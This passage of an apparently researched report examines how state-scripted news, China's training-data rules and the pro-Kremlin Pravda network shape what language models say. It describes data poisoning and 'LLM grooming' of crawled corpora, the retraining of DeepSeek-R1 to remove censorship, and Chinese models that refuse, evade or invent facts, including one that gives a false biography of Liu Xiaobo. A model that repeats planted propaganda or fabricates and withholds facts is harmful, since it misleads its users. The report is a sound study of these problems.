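The answers on elections show how erratic such a small model can be. Even the base model's answer was fairly positive, and the version trained on CulturaX described a multi-party system that does not exist. The averages over 144 questions are more reliable than any one pair of answers.

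The comparison of scripted with unscripted news is the most useful part of the experiment. Both kinds of article are in Chinese and come from state-controlled mainland newspapers, so language and culture can't easily explain why the scripted ones had a larger effect. But the articles were matched on topics as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so scripted articles might still mention national leaders more often than unscripted ones on the same topic.

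The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Traditional Chinese, then Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with Simplified Chinese. English answers about China shifted less than Chinese ones, and answers about other countries hardly changed. The effect in Traditional Chinese is another reason to doubt that the Traditional answers in the study by Ahmed and colleagues are an uncensored baseline.

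An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that the experiment does not resemble real training. The referee argued that a commercial corpus mixes state news with neutral and critical text, whereas this small model was trained on an almost uniform set of propaganda, so its agreement with that propaganda was unsurprising. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large share of the open data on sensitive political subjects, and that the model went through post-training after the state news. They also acknowledge that text from late in training usually has more influence than earlier text, which would exaggerate the effect.

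The direction of the effect seems reliable, since it appeared again in Llama 3.1 8B and in a version of the experiment that adjusted fewer weights. But the referee is right about its size, and the 80% figure should not be applied to ChatGPT. The effect shrank when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial developers do far more post-training than this, presumably in many languages, which may weaken the effect further.

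### The same question in Chinese and English

If a model's answers draw mainly on text in the language of the question, then a model trained on a lot of Chinese state news should give answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In a preregistered study in November 2023, the team asked GPT-3.5 questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that evaluators could compare both answers in one language without knowing which was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese and familiar with the country's politics, then chose the more favourable answer.

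For the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on average. For 191 questions about other countries and leaders, they chose it 52.8% of the time on average, which is close to chance. But on some of these 191 questions they clearly preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt, and on others they clearly preferred the answer to the English prompt.

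A larger test, with a language model as judge, helps to explain the split. The team asked four models 828 questions about six countries. On China, the answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable in these shares of comparisons:

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

The judges showed no clear preference on Britain and the United States, so the models weren't simply more polite about every government in Chinese. On Russia and North Korea, the Chinese-prompted answers won between 53.5% and 77.8% of comparisons. Chinese state media often defend these governments, which would explain the result, but so would Chinese public opinion. Within each company's pair, the more capable model had the larger gap, as one would expect if bigger models retain more of their training data, but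 two pairs are weak evidence.

The test records which of two answers is kinder to the government, so the percentages show how consistent the difference is but give little indication of its size. A model that criticised Xi severely in English and slightly less severely in Chinese would add to the 75.3%. Hendrix (2026) goes further than the test supports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, telling readers to expect their chatbot to "parrot propaganda".

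The team had written the questions themselves, so in a fifth study they used questions from real users. Most came from WildChat, a set of conversations that people shared with researchers in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Waight and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, about half the users wanted text written for them, often for school or work, and about 30% wanted information or an opinion, for example on how to judge the former premier Li Keqiang.

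The team repeated the test with 822 WildChat prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party. Because a referee worried that WildChat's volunteers might be unusual, the team added 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese, so the team's own choice of questions is unlikely to have produced the gap.

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English doesn't establish why they differ. English-language news about China's government is often critical, so some of the difference may come from that criticism and not from Chinese state media. People who write in Chinese may also be prouder of their country than outsiders are, even without scripted news. Post-training could contribute too, if developers teach a model to discuss authoritarian governments critically and do most of this work in English. Waight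 and colleagues recognise that their main difficulty is separating state influence from the general tone of Chinese text. The two audits can't do this on their own, so the researchers rely on the scripted and unscripted articles in the Llama experiment.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tests whether the pattern extends beyond China. The test only works for languages whose text comes mostly from one country, as Turkmen text does from Turkmenistan. Spanish text comes from some twenty countries with different governments, so no single government can dominate a model's Spanish training data. Waight and colleagues therefore limited the study to countries with at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They also required that the language appear in Common Crawl and that GPT-4o translate it reliably, which left 37 countries.

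China would have narrowly met the 70% condition, since the paper puts its share of Chinese speakers at about 71%. Yang puts it at nine in ten, presumably because the two sources count speakers differently. China is not among the 37 countries, so they are a separate test of the idea.

The team put about 134 questions per country to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with each country's score in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were somewhat more critical.

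The pattern held when the team replaced English with Spanish, and mostly held with Chinese, so a hostile English-language press doesn't fully explain it. It generally disappeared when the team used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, which suggests that these languages don't make models more positive about politics in general. Questions about leaders produced much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions, especially with the Claude models, probably because those models tend to avoid judging politicians.

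The result is a correlation, as the paper's abstract says, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways. All six countries in the top press-freedom category are Nordic or Baltic: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden. The six in the bottom category are India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. Incomes, political culture and the amount of text online also vary with press freedom. In a small language with few independent websites, official pages could dominate the corpus even if the government censored nobody. The thousands of questions don't help much to separate these factors, because there are only 37 countries to compare.

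Waight and colleagues submitted the paper in October 2024, and the models it tested were out of date by the time it appeared. Good Authority describes them as essentially retired. For the companion website, the team repeated the memorization test and both kinds of language comparison on newer models. They ran the international comparison across 38 countries on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, and also added models from DeepSeek and from xAI, the maker of Grok. The pattern remained, so it isn't a quirk of early chatbots, but the rival explanations are still possible because newer models learn from the same unequal supply of text.

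### Why the influence is probably unintended

Chinese officials were scripting the news for Chinese readers long before there were chatbots to influence. The scripted newspaper articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Waight and colleagues think the people who built web archives and turned them into training data unintentionally extended the reach of China's media controls, perhaps without the Chinese government noticing. The process resembles data poisoning, in which someone places documents in a corpus to change a model's behaviour, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

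This argument rests on timing and on the purpose of the text. The team did not examine government documents or interview officials, so it can't rule out that someone in the Publicity Department thought of language models in the later years. The argument also covers only the past, and publishing the study presumably makes deliberate attempts a little more likely.

They suggest three conditions under which an institution would have the most influence:

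1. It produces a large part of what exists on a subject.
2. It repeats its key ideas in very consistent wording, which makes them easy for a model to learn.
3. Its language is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country.

China clearly meets the first two conditions on its own politics. It meets the third less well, because Chinese is common on the internet and almost three in ten speakers live outside China. If the conditions are right, a smaller authoritarian state with its own language could influence answers in that language more than China influences answers in Chinese, with far less effort.

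The team tested the language condition on a subject with no party line, the ages at which children should be vaccinated. They collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus for the right ages, using each country's language. The models mostly gave the American schedule, whatever the language. But where a country's recommendation differed from the American one, they were more likely to give the local answer when a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. The team estimates that GPT-4o would give the local answer 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% for one with 98%.

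This supports the idea that a government has more influence over a language it has largely to itself, but it also suggests a limit. Even at 98%, GPT-4o would miss the official local schedule in five out of six cases, although a health ministry publishes it in standard wording and has little competition as an official source. A text common in English can evidently override a local one, at least on questions people ask everywhere.

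### Added praise or missing criticism

Waight and colleagues attribute the influence to both flooding and censorship, but most of the direct evidence in their paper concerns flooding. Good Authority stresses censorship, and explains the results by saying that text from countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam contains less criticism of the government.

The searches of CulturaX and the memorization tests cannot find articles that censors deleted. The match rates also cannot separate the effects of censorship and flooding, because they are shares of the documents that remain. If 24% of the documents on a political subject contain state phrasing, the state may have published a lot or kept others from publishing.

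The Llama experiment isolates the effect of flooding. The team removed nothing from the model's original corpus, so the added articles must have caused the change. Flooding can therefore work without censorship, at least on a small model trained on little other Chinese text. The vaccine test also supports this, since health ministries influenced some of the answers without silencing anyone.

But the model in the Llama experiment also became more favourable to China's government after training on the third kind of text, a CulturaX sample from which the team had removed everything that resembled a state-coordinated article. Perhaps the matching missed some state-influenced text, or the sample contained a good deal of ordinary patriotism. Criticism may also have been missing because censors had deleted it or people had been too frightened to write it. The experiment did not include uncensored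 Chinese text for comparison, which could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The language comparisons measure the combined effect of everything in the corpus. The international study comes closest to separating censorship from flooding, because the team repeated the analysis with separate measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political institutions. One covers how often a government blocks political information online, which is censorship. Another rates how far the media deliver a single political doctrine, which is closer to flooding. Both were associated with more favourable answers in the national language. But the team examined each measure on its own, and governments that do one usually do the other, so 37 countries are probably too few to show which matters more. An experiment could separate the two effects by removing critical documents from a corpus,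 leaving the state's own text unchanged, and training a model on what remained.

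## China's rules for training data and the models built under them

China also censors language models directly, through rules that require developers to filter their training data.

The legal basis for China's rules is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Laboratories that build models without offering them to that public are exempt. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The Measures also ban content that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

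The Measures require developers to use lawful sources of training data, work to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", and explain to inspectors where it came from. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the problem. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment.

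### Source checks, filters and refusal tests

The details first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The current text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard of the same name (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The prefix GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its stated purposes include supporting the registration of AI services, so a developer who ignored it would presumably have trouble registering.

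Developers must screen for "illegal and unhealthy" information, which covers 29 kinds of risk. Eight count as violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity, and "false and harmful information". The other 21 concern discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, such as breaches of privacy. Much of the list would be familiar to developers in other countries, but CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a related draft, notes that "safety" here also means censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in a bad light.

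The main numerical requirements have not changed since the 2024 version.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collecting from it | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
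| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Developers may not use any text from a source that fails the 5% test. If 60 of the 1,000 articles on a foreign newspaper's website break the rules, the developer must exclude the whole site, including the other 940 articles, even those on unrelated topics such as football. If only 40 broke the rules, the developer could filter out those 40 and keep the rest. The test therefore most affects sites that often write about Chinese politics, and it removes more of their text than the state objects to.

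How much it removes depends on what counts as a source. Under the standard's definition, a source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open training dataset. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Hardly any website could supply 1% of a web-scale corpus, so developers presumably count a large dataset as one source, at least for this rule. If they do the same for the 5% test, the newspaper could pass as a tiny part of a mostly harmless dataset, and only the filters would remove its 60 offending articles.

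Those filters have to cover all the training data. Developers can use keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. For the safety assessment they need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values, and they should update it every week. The companion standard also requires them to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language and to record the web address of every page they use, and it recommends checking for data poisoning.

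Both standards also require a developer who uses foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, though neither gives a figure. The companion standard applies this to each training batch. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so most of the Traditional Chinese text that Ahmed and colleagues used as their less censored comparison would count as foreign. Domestic text comes from a web that the state has already censored and filled with its own phrasing, and from sites such as Baidu Baike. Guaranteeing this text a share of every batch could increase the effect of flooding even if officials wrote nothing new.

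The 2024 version also barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. A strict reading would have excluded all of Chinese Wikipedia, including its chemistry articles. Both 2025 standards omit this restriction, so developers may now have more room to use harmless pages from blocked sites, although the source test and the filters still apply.

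For China's refusal tests, developers must write at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that avoided every question about China would fail, so developers have to give it acceptable things to say, not only limit what it knows. The Interim Measures also call for public platforms that supply training data, which would let the state provide some of the training text itself.

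### Enforcement

According to an introduction to the English translation of the 2025 standard, it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. There is some evidence of enforcement, mostly from the regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) showing that 238 AI services registered in 2024. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It reported that, in Beijing, the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for web crawling, while two other companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

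BaiChuan's case is the most direct sign that regulators influence the training data as well as the models' answers. But the passage Pan and Xu quote does not name the sources BaiChuan dropped or explain what was wrong with them. They also quote the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, which found that the CAC's compliance audits focused on whether models gave appropriate answers to political questions. Answers are much easier to check than a corpus of trillions of tokens, so developers probably have a stronger reason to train models to answer appropriately than to find every forbidden page.

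A newer campaign has produced larger numbers. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts by early September 2026. The campaign targets AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so these figures cover what people did with AI tools rather than what developers trained them on.

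### How the models answer

Xu Xu and Jennifer Pan, one of Roberts's co-authors, compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They put the questions to each of nine models, generally in 100 separate conversations, and changed the order every time.

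When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the five American ones.

| Model | Year tested | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models (GPT and Llama 2) | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The difference in accuracy was less consistent. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, for example if it didn't mention that Gao Yu is a journalist whom China arrested. DeepSeek had the highest rate of such answers, at about 22%. The lowest rate among the Chinese models was 8.3%, within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%.

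Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer:

- **Refutation.** The model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist.
- **Avoidance.** The model leaves out the main facts. An answer about internet censorship described the government managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall.
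- **Fabrication.** The model makes something up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gaps that censorship leaves in Chinese training data could explain some of this, but they should matter much less when the question is in English and the model can draw on text published abroad. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the questions in English with every model except Ernie Bot. The models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese, as would be expected if missing data played a part. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. A shortage of uncensored Chinese text can't easily explain refusals in English. Deliberate training could, since a developer who trained a model to avoid a subject would want it to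 do so in any language.

Thirty of the 145 questions concerned less sensitive subjects, which people in China can look up on Baidu. On these, the Chinese models refused much less often and came closer to the foreign models. This is evidence against explanations such as weaker technology or generally more cautious companies, which should affect these questions too.

The English results are better evidence that developers chose to restrict the models than of how they did it. A developer could train a model to refuse, or could filter English pages out of its training data, as the keyword lists for each language now require. Pan and Xu also counted short answers as refusals if they contained phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know", so a model that lacked the information could be counted as refusing.

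The study also cannot prove that regulation caused the difference. Pan and Xu could only compare existing models, which differ in their developers, data, size and age as well as in the laws that apply to them. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the Interim Measures, refused least often, which is consistent with the rules making models more restrictive. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu suggest that its academic origins may explain the result. They consider regulation a likely cause and accept that training data and engineering choices may contribute.

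The researchers also accessed the models through programming interfaces, which can bypass the extra filters in consumer apps. When they tested Ernie Bot by hand, it responded to some questions by suggesting a new subject and erasing the conversation. In another test, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

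### Knowledge withheld and knowledge never learned

The invented biography of Liu Xiaobo could have two causes. The model may have learned about him from its corpus and then been trained in post-training not to tell the truth, or the corpus may have contained so little about him that the model guessed. More training by another developer may recover the facts in the first case, but not in the second, because the model never learned them.

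Early in 2025 the American search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download and alter. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team felt they could not use R1's reasoning until they had dealt with its bias and censorship. The company gave R1 additional post-training and called the result *R1 1776*. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity describes *R1 1776* as fully "uncensored", with its reasoning ability intact.

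R1 1776 shows that a developer can change a Chinese model's behaviour without access to its original training corpus. It is weaker evidence that R1 had already learned the facts. Perplexity chose sensitive subjects and trained the model to discuss them, so the new training could have taught it facts that R1 lacked, as well as making it more likely to state those R1 had learned.

Other results suggest that R1 did have a good deal of information on the topics it censored. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined its answers on 646 politically sensitive topics and found that sensitive terms could appear in its written reasoning but not in its answer. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them, so R1 probably had much of the same information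 and learned to withhold it later. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, though, because it used only prompts that R1 censored and left out any that only V3 would censor.

Another case separates the effects of the original corpus from those of later training more clearly. DeepSeek also made a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's output. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that this model refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. It must have learned these refusals from DeepSeek's additional training, because Llama's original corpus was chosen by Meta, which has no reason to follow Chinese data rules.

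The strongest evidence that Chinese models withhold knowledge comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues. They tested Chinese models on 90 questions about 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. An American model supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain, and another American model checked them. Across ten answers to each question, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave 26% of the facts. After honesty training on unrelated subjects, it gave 73%.

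The training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so Qwen3 must have learned these facts earlier. Perplexity's training, by contrast, might have taught such facts to its model. Casademunt and colleagues also found that the Qwen3 models could often recognise their own false answers, in some tests almost as well as an uncensored model could. Other methods uncovered more facts in larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5, but none eliminated all false answers.

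The researchers preferred questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered truthfully to questions that it always refused. This favours subjects the model had learned something about, so the 73% is not an estimate of how much Chinese models have learned about censored subjects in general. The model must have learned the facts that the researchers got out of it, but the remaining 27% are ambiguous. It may never have learned them, may still have been withholding them, or may have left them out as unimportant.

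These results also suggest that corpus filtering in China has been far from complete. Under the standard's thresholds, a corpus of a billion documents could pass with 40 million that a human checker would reject, as long as automated tools flagged no more than 20 million of them. Removing all such documents might make the refusal test harder to pass, since a model trained on no text about Falun Gong would have trouble recognising that it should refuse questions about it.

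## The Pravda network and web crawlers

China's data rules bind only developers who serve the public in mainland China. Russia has no comparable power over OpenAI or Meta, but anyone can publish pages for their crawlers to find. The Pravda network, a group of automated pro-Kremlin news sites, has published more than 15 million articles since June 2023. Researchers disagree about whether its operators intend the articles for language models, and have so far traced the text only as far as Common Crawl.

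### A network of copies

*Portal Kombat* (2024) exposed a network of at least 193 sites publishing pro-Russian content. The report came from VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. The sites began with local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. They turned to the occupied territories the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. Many of the newer sites have "pravda", Russian for "truth", in their addresses, but they have no link with the Russian news outlets of that name.

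DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, connects the sites to TigerWeb, a web agency in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's website used the same Google advertising code as 14 of the early news sites. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, was building a Crimean news aggregator as early as 2011, and the network's oldest articles date from March 2014. Shevchenko also worked for a state-owned technology company in Crimea, and TigerWeb has clients close to the occupation government. These connections make state backing plausible, but they are not direct evidence that the state ordered or paid for the network.

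Software copies posts from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, official websites and state news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, then translates and republishes them on the sites, which do no reporting of their own. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages by October 28, 2026. The English-language hub has 2.4 million of them. VIGINUM counted more sites, presumably because it included the older local ones.

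The most quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is an early 2025 estimate by the American Sunlight Project (ASP), a Washington group that studies disinformation. For *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), ASP counted the articles that ten of the 97 sites it knew of published in 48 hours. It then scaled the average of 213 articles per site up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles counted. The American site, which was not among the ten, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten combined.

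ASP therefore expected its estimate to be too low. It was too low for 2025, for which CheckFirst counts 6.8 million articles, but it looks too high for 2024. CheckFirst's totals leave only about 3 million articles for the 19 months from June 2023 to the end of 2024, though some of the difference may come from duplicates that CheckFirst removed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, nevertheless gives 3.6 million as the output for 2024 alone.

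In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder. In October 2026 the network was still publishing about 18,000 articles a day, close to its average for 2025.

### Readers, search engines or models

Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. A month later it was publishing more than 955 articles a day. At least half of the 67 Telegram channels the sites link to had eight subscribers or fewer. The network's 12 working accounts on X had about 24 followers each, and all followed one another.

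ASP infers that the intended audience is automated. It gave the name LLM grooming to publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite it. The sites are hard for people to use because they have no search function, photos overlap or sit out of place, and scrolling often fails. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has a well-designed website, so Russian propagandists can evidently build a usable site when they want human readers. The network also puts the same article on dozens of sites and, as VIGINUM had found, optimises its pages for search engines, which use crawlers too. ASP dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

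The timing is the weakest of these arguments because the same report elsewhere dates the founding to early 2022, and Shevchenko's aggregators are much older. Low readership is better evidence. It suggests that the network isn't making a serious effort to attract regular visitors, but it is consistent with several other purposes.

One possible motive is search ranking. A site with almost no regular readers can still be useful to its operators if its pages turn up when someone searches for an obscure story. ASP itself lists two further motives that could coexist with LLM grooming: saturating the web so that people and other websites come across the material, and making claims more believable by repeating them in many places.

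DFRLab's 2025 investigation listed getting round sanctions as another purpose of the network, along with reaching a wider audience. The EU has banned several Russian state outlets, but sites that copy their articles keep the text available there. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) described the network as still exploiting gaps in the EU's enforcement.

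The operators may also want to impress whoever pays them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. The paper is describing such campaigns in general, but a contractor paid for volume would want to report millions of articles in 47 languages and would have little reason to fix the sites' scrolling.

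The choice of targets is mixed evidence on whether the operators are targeting training data. New domains appeared about two months before the European Parliament and Georgian elections of 2024, and an American site appeared the day before that year's presidential election. Text published so late could reach voters through a chatbot's retrieval, but not through training. However, the network also has sites in Welsh and Basque, whose readers could nearly all use the English, Spanish or French ones. Small languages would be a sensible choice for someone targeting training data, because a corpus holds little other text in them. But ASP found nothing about Basque communities on the Basque site, so the operators may have added languages simply because automatic translation made it easy.

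If the network is meant to influence training, it is rather poorly designed. Dozens of identical English articles wouldn't survive deduplication, and clumsy translations might fail a quality filter. The translations would at least not count as duplicates, because a program that compares wording wouldn't recognise a Basque article as a copy of a Russian one.

Language models may well be among the intended audiences, but the sites' behaviour alone does not justify the "almost certainly" in DFRLab's audit.

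### From 37 pages to 40,000

Crawlers collect the pages whatever the operators intend. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the whole archive as of November 2024. Common Crawl then began storing pages from the network's main domain, news-pravda.com, much faster, and by November 2025 the archive had roughly 40,000 articles. DFRLab attributes this partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, which let a crawler find articles without using the faulty scrolling. These files also help Google's crawler, so they are evidence that the operators wanted machines to find their pages, but not that they wanted language models to learn from them.

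DFRLab thinks the crawler had also come to treat the domain as more valuable. Links from other sites may have contributed, because crawlers use links to find pages and often to prioritize them. By March 2025, CheckFirst had found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language versions of Wikipedia. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, reports in *Link by link* that hundreds of web pages cite the network.

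The network had also moved its separate national sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com in the autumn of 2024, just before the increase, so links that had been spread over many domains now led to one. The rise from 37 may therefore be smaller than it looks. If DFRLab counted only pages at the new address, it would have missed any that Common Crawl had stored under the old ones.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 300 billion pages, so even 40,000 English articles from the network are only about one page in 7.5 million. If the English site grew at the same pace as the whole network, it had about 1.5 million articles by November 2025, and Common Crawl had stored less than 3% of them. By comparison, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents with Chinese state phrasing in a single cleaned corpus.

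DFRLab concedes that the number of pages is small but expects them to "almost certainly skew" models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites an experiment in which as few as 250 planted documents compromised a model, so a small share of a corpus doesn't guarantee a small effect. But the prediction depends on how much else the corpus contains on each subject. The war in Ukraine has produced an enormous amount of journalism, and 40,000 pages would add little to it. If no reliable outlet has covered an invented story, a few dozen pages could be nearly everything the corpus contains about it. DFRLab did not sort the pages by subject, so its count doesn't show how common such stories are among them.

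A much larger count shows how easily an audit of this kind can go wrong. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the network and found almost 2 million documents from 2024 alone, excluding those in English. But 3,783 documents were from 2013, before the network's oldest known article. More than two thirds of all the documents found were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Slovakia has a daily newspaper called *Pravda*, and Ukraine has an independent news site called *Ukrainska Pravda*, so the total probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

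The same mistake may explain Brandizzi's most alarming result. In the high-quality part of Nemotron, a training dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, 30 documents per million came from the listed domains, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that propaganda is getting through the quality filters. But if many of the documents are real newspaper articles, the filters were working as intended, and a developer who blocked the whole list would lose Ukrainian reporting on the war along with the propaganda.

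### Reliable outlets block crawlers more often

The share of propaganda in an archive also depends on how much reliable text the archive contains. Many reputable publishers charge readers for access, and a growing number tell AI crawlers not to collect their pages.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules against 63 AI crawlers and similar programs. Both lists of sites came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets by hand. Among the sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

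The team also used the Internet Archive's copies to see how the rules had changed. The figures for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, matter most here.

| Date | Reputable sites that bar CCBot | Misinformation sites that bar CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Suppose 100 reputable sites and 20 misinformation sites cover a subject. If all of them allow CCBot, misinformation sites make up 17% of the sites it can crawl. At the blocking rates for May 2025, it can crawl only about 52 of the reputable sites and 19 of the misinformation sites, so the misinformation share rises to 27% even though nobody has published anything new. Censorship has a similar effect in the earlier protest example, but here the publishers themselves withhold the text, and only from crawlers.

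This calculation assumes that crawlers obey robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did so. Sites can also block crawlers by refusing their requests. To measure this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage while posing as Anthropic's crawlers ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. For ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For Anthropic-AI, 18.0% and 10.2% did. At least for these two crawlers, the two groups therefore differ much less in actual blocking than in their robots.txt rules.

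Sites are open to AI crawlers by default, and misinformation sites probably stay open mostly through inaction. A quarter of them had no valid robots.txt file, and few of the others mentioned AI in theirs. The same could be true of the Pravda network. The study's ratings mainly cover English-language outlets and include many kinds of sites, so its rates describe the web in which the network operates more than state propaganda.

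Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar divide using a wider range of ratings. Among news outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, let in OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other companies' crawlers, a difference Bouchaud and Ramaciotti link to licensing agreements. A company that can afford such agreements can replace some of the missing journalism, but developers who depend on Common Crawl cannot. DFRLab expects these same developers to have the weakest filters against propaganda.

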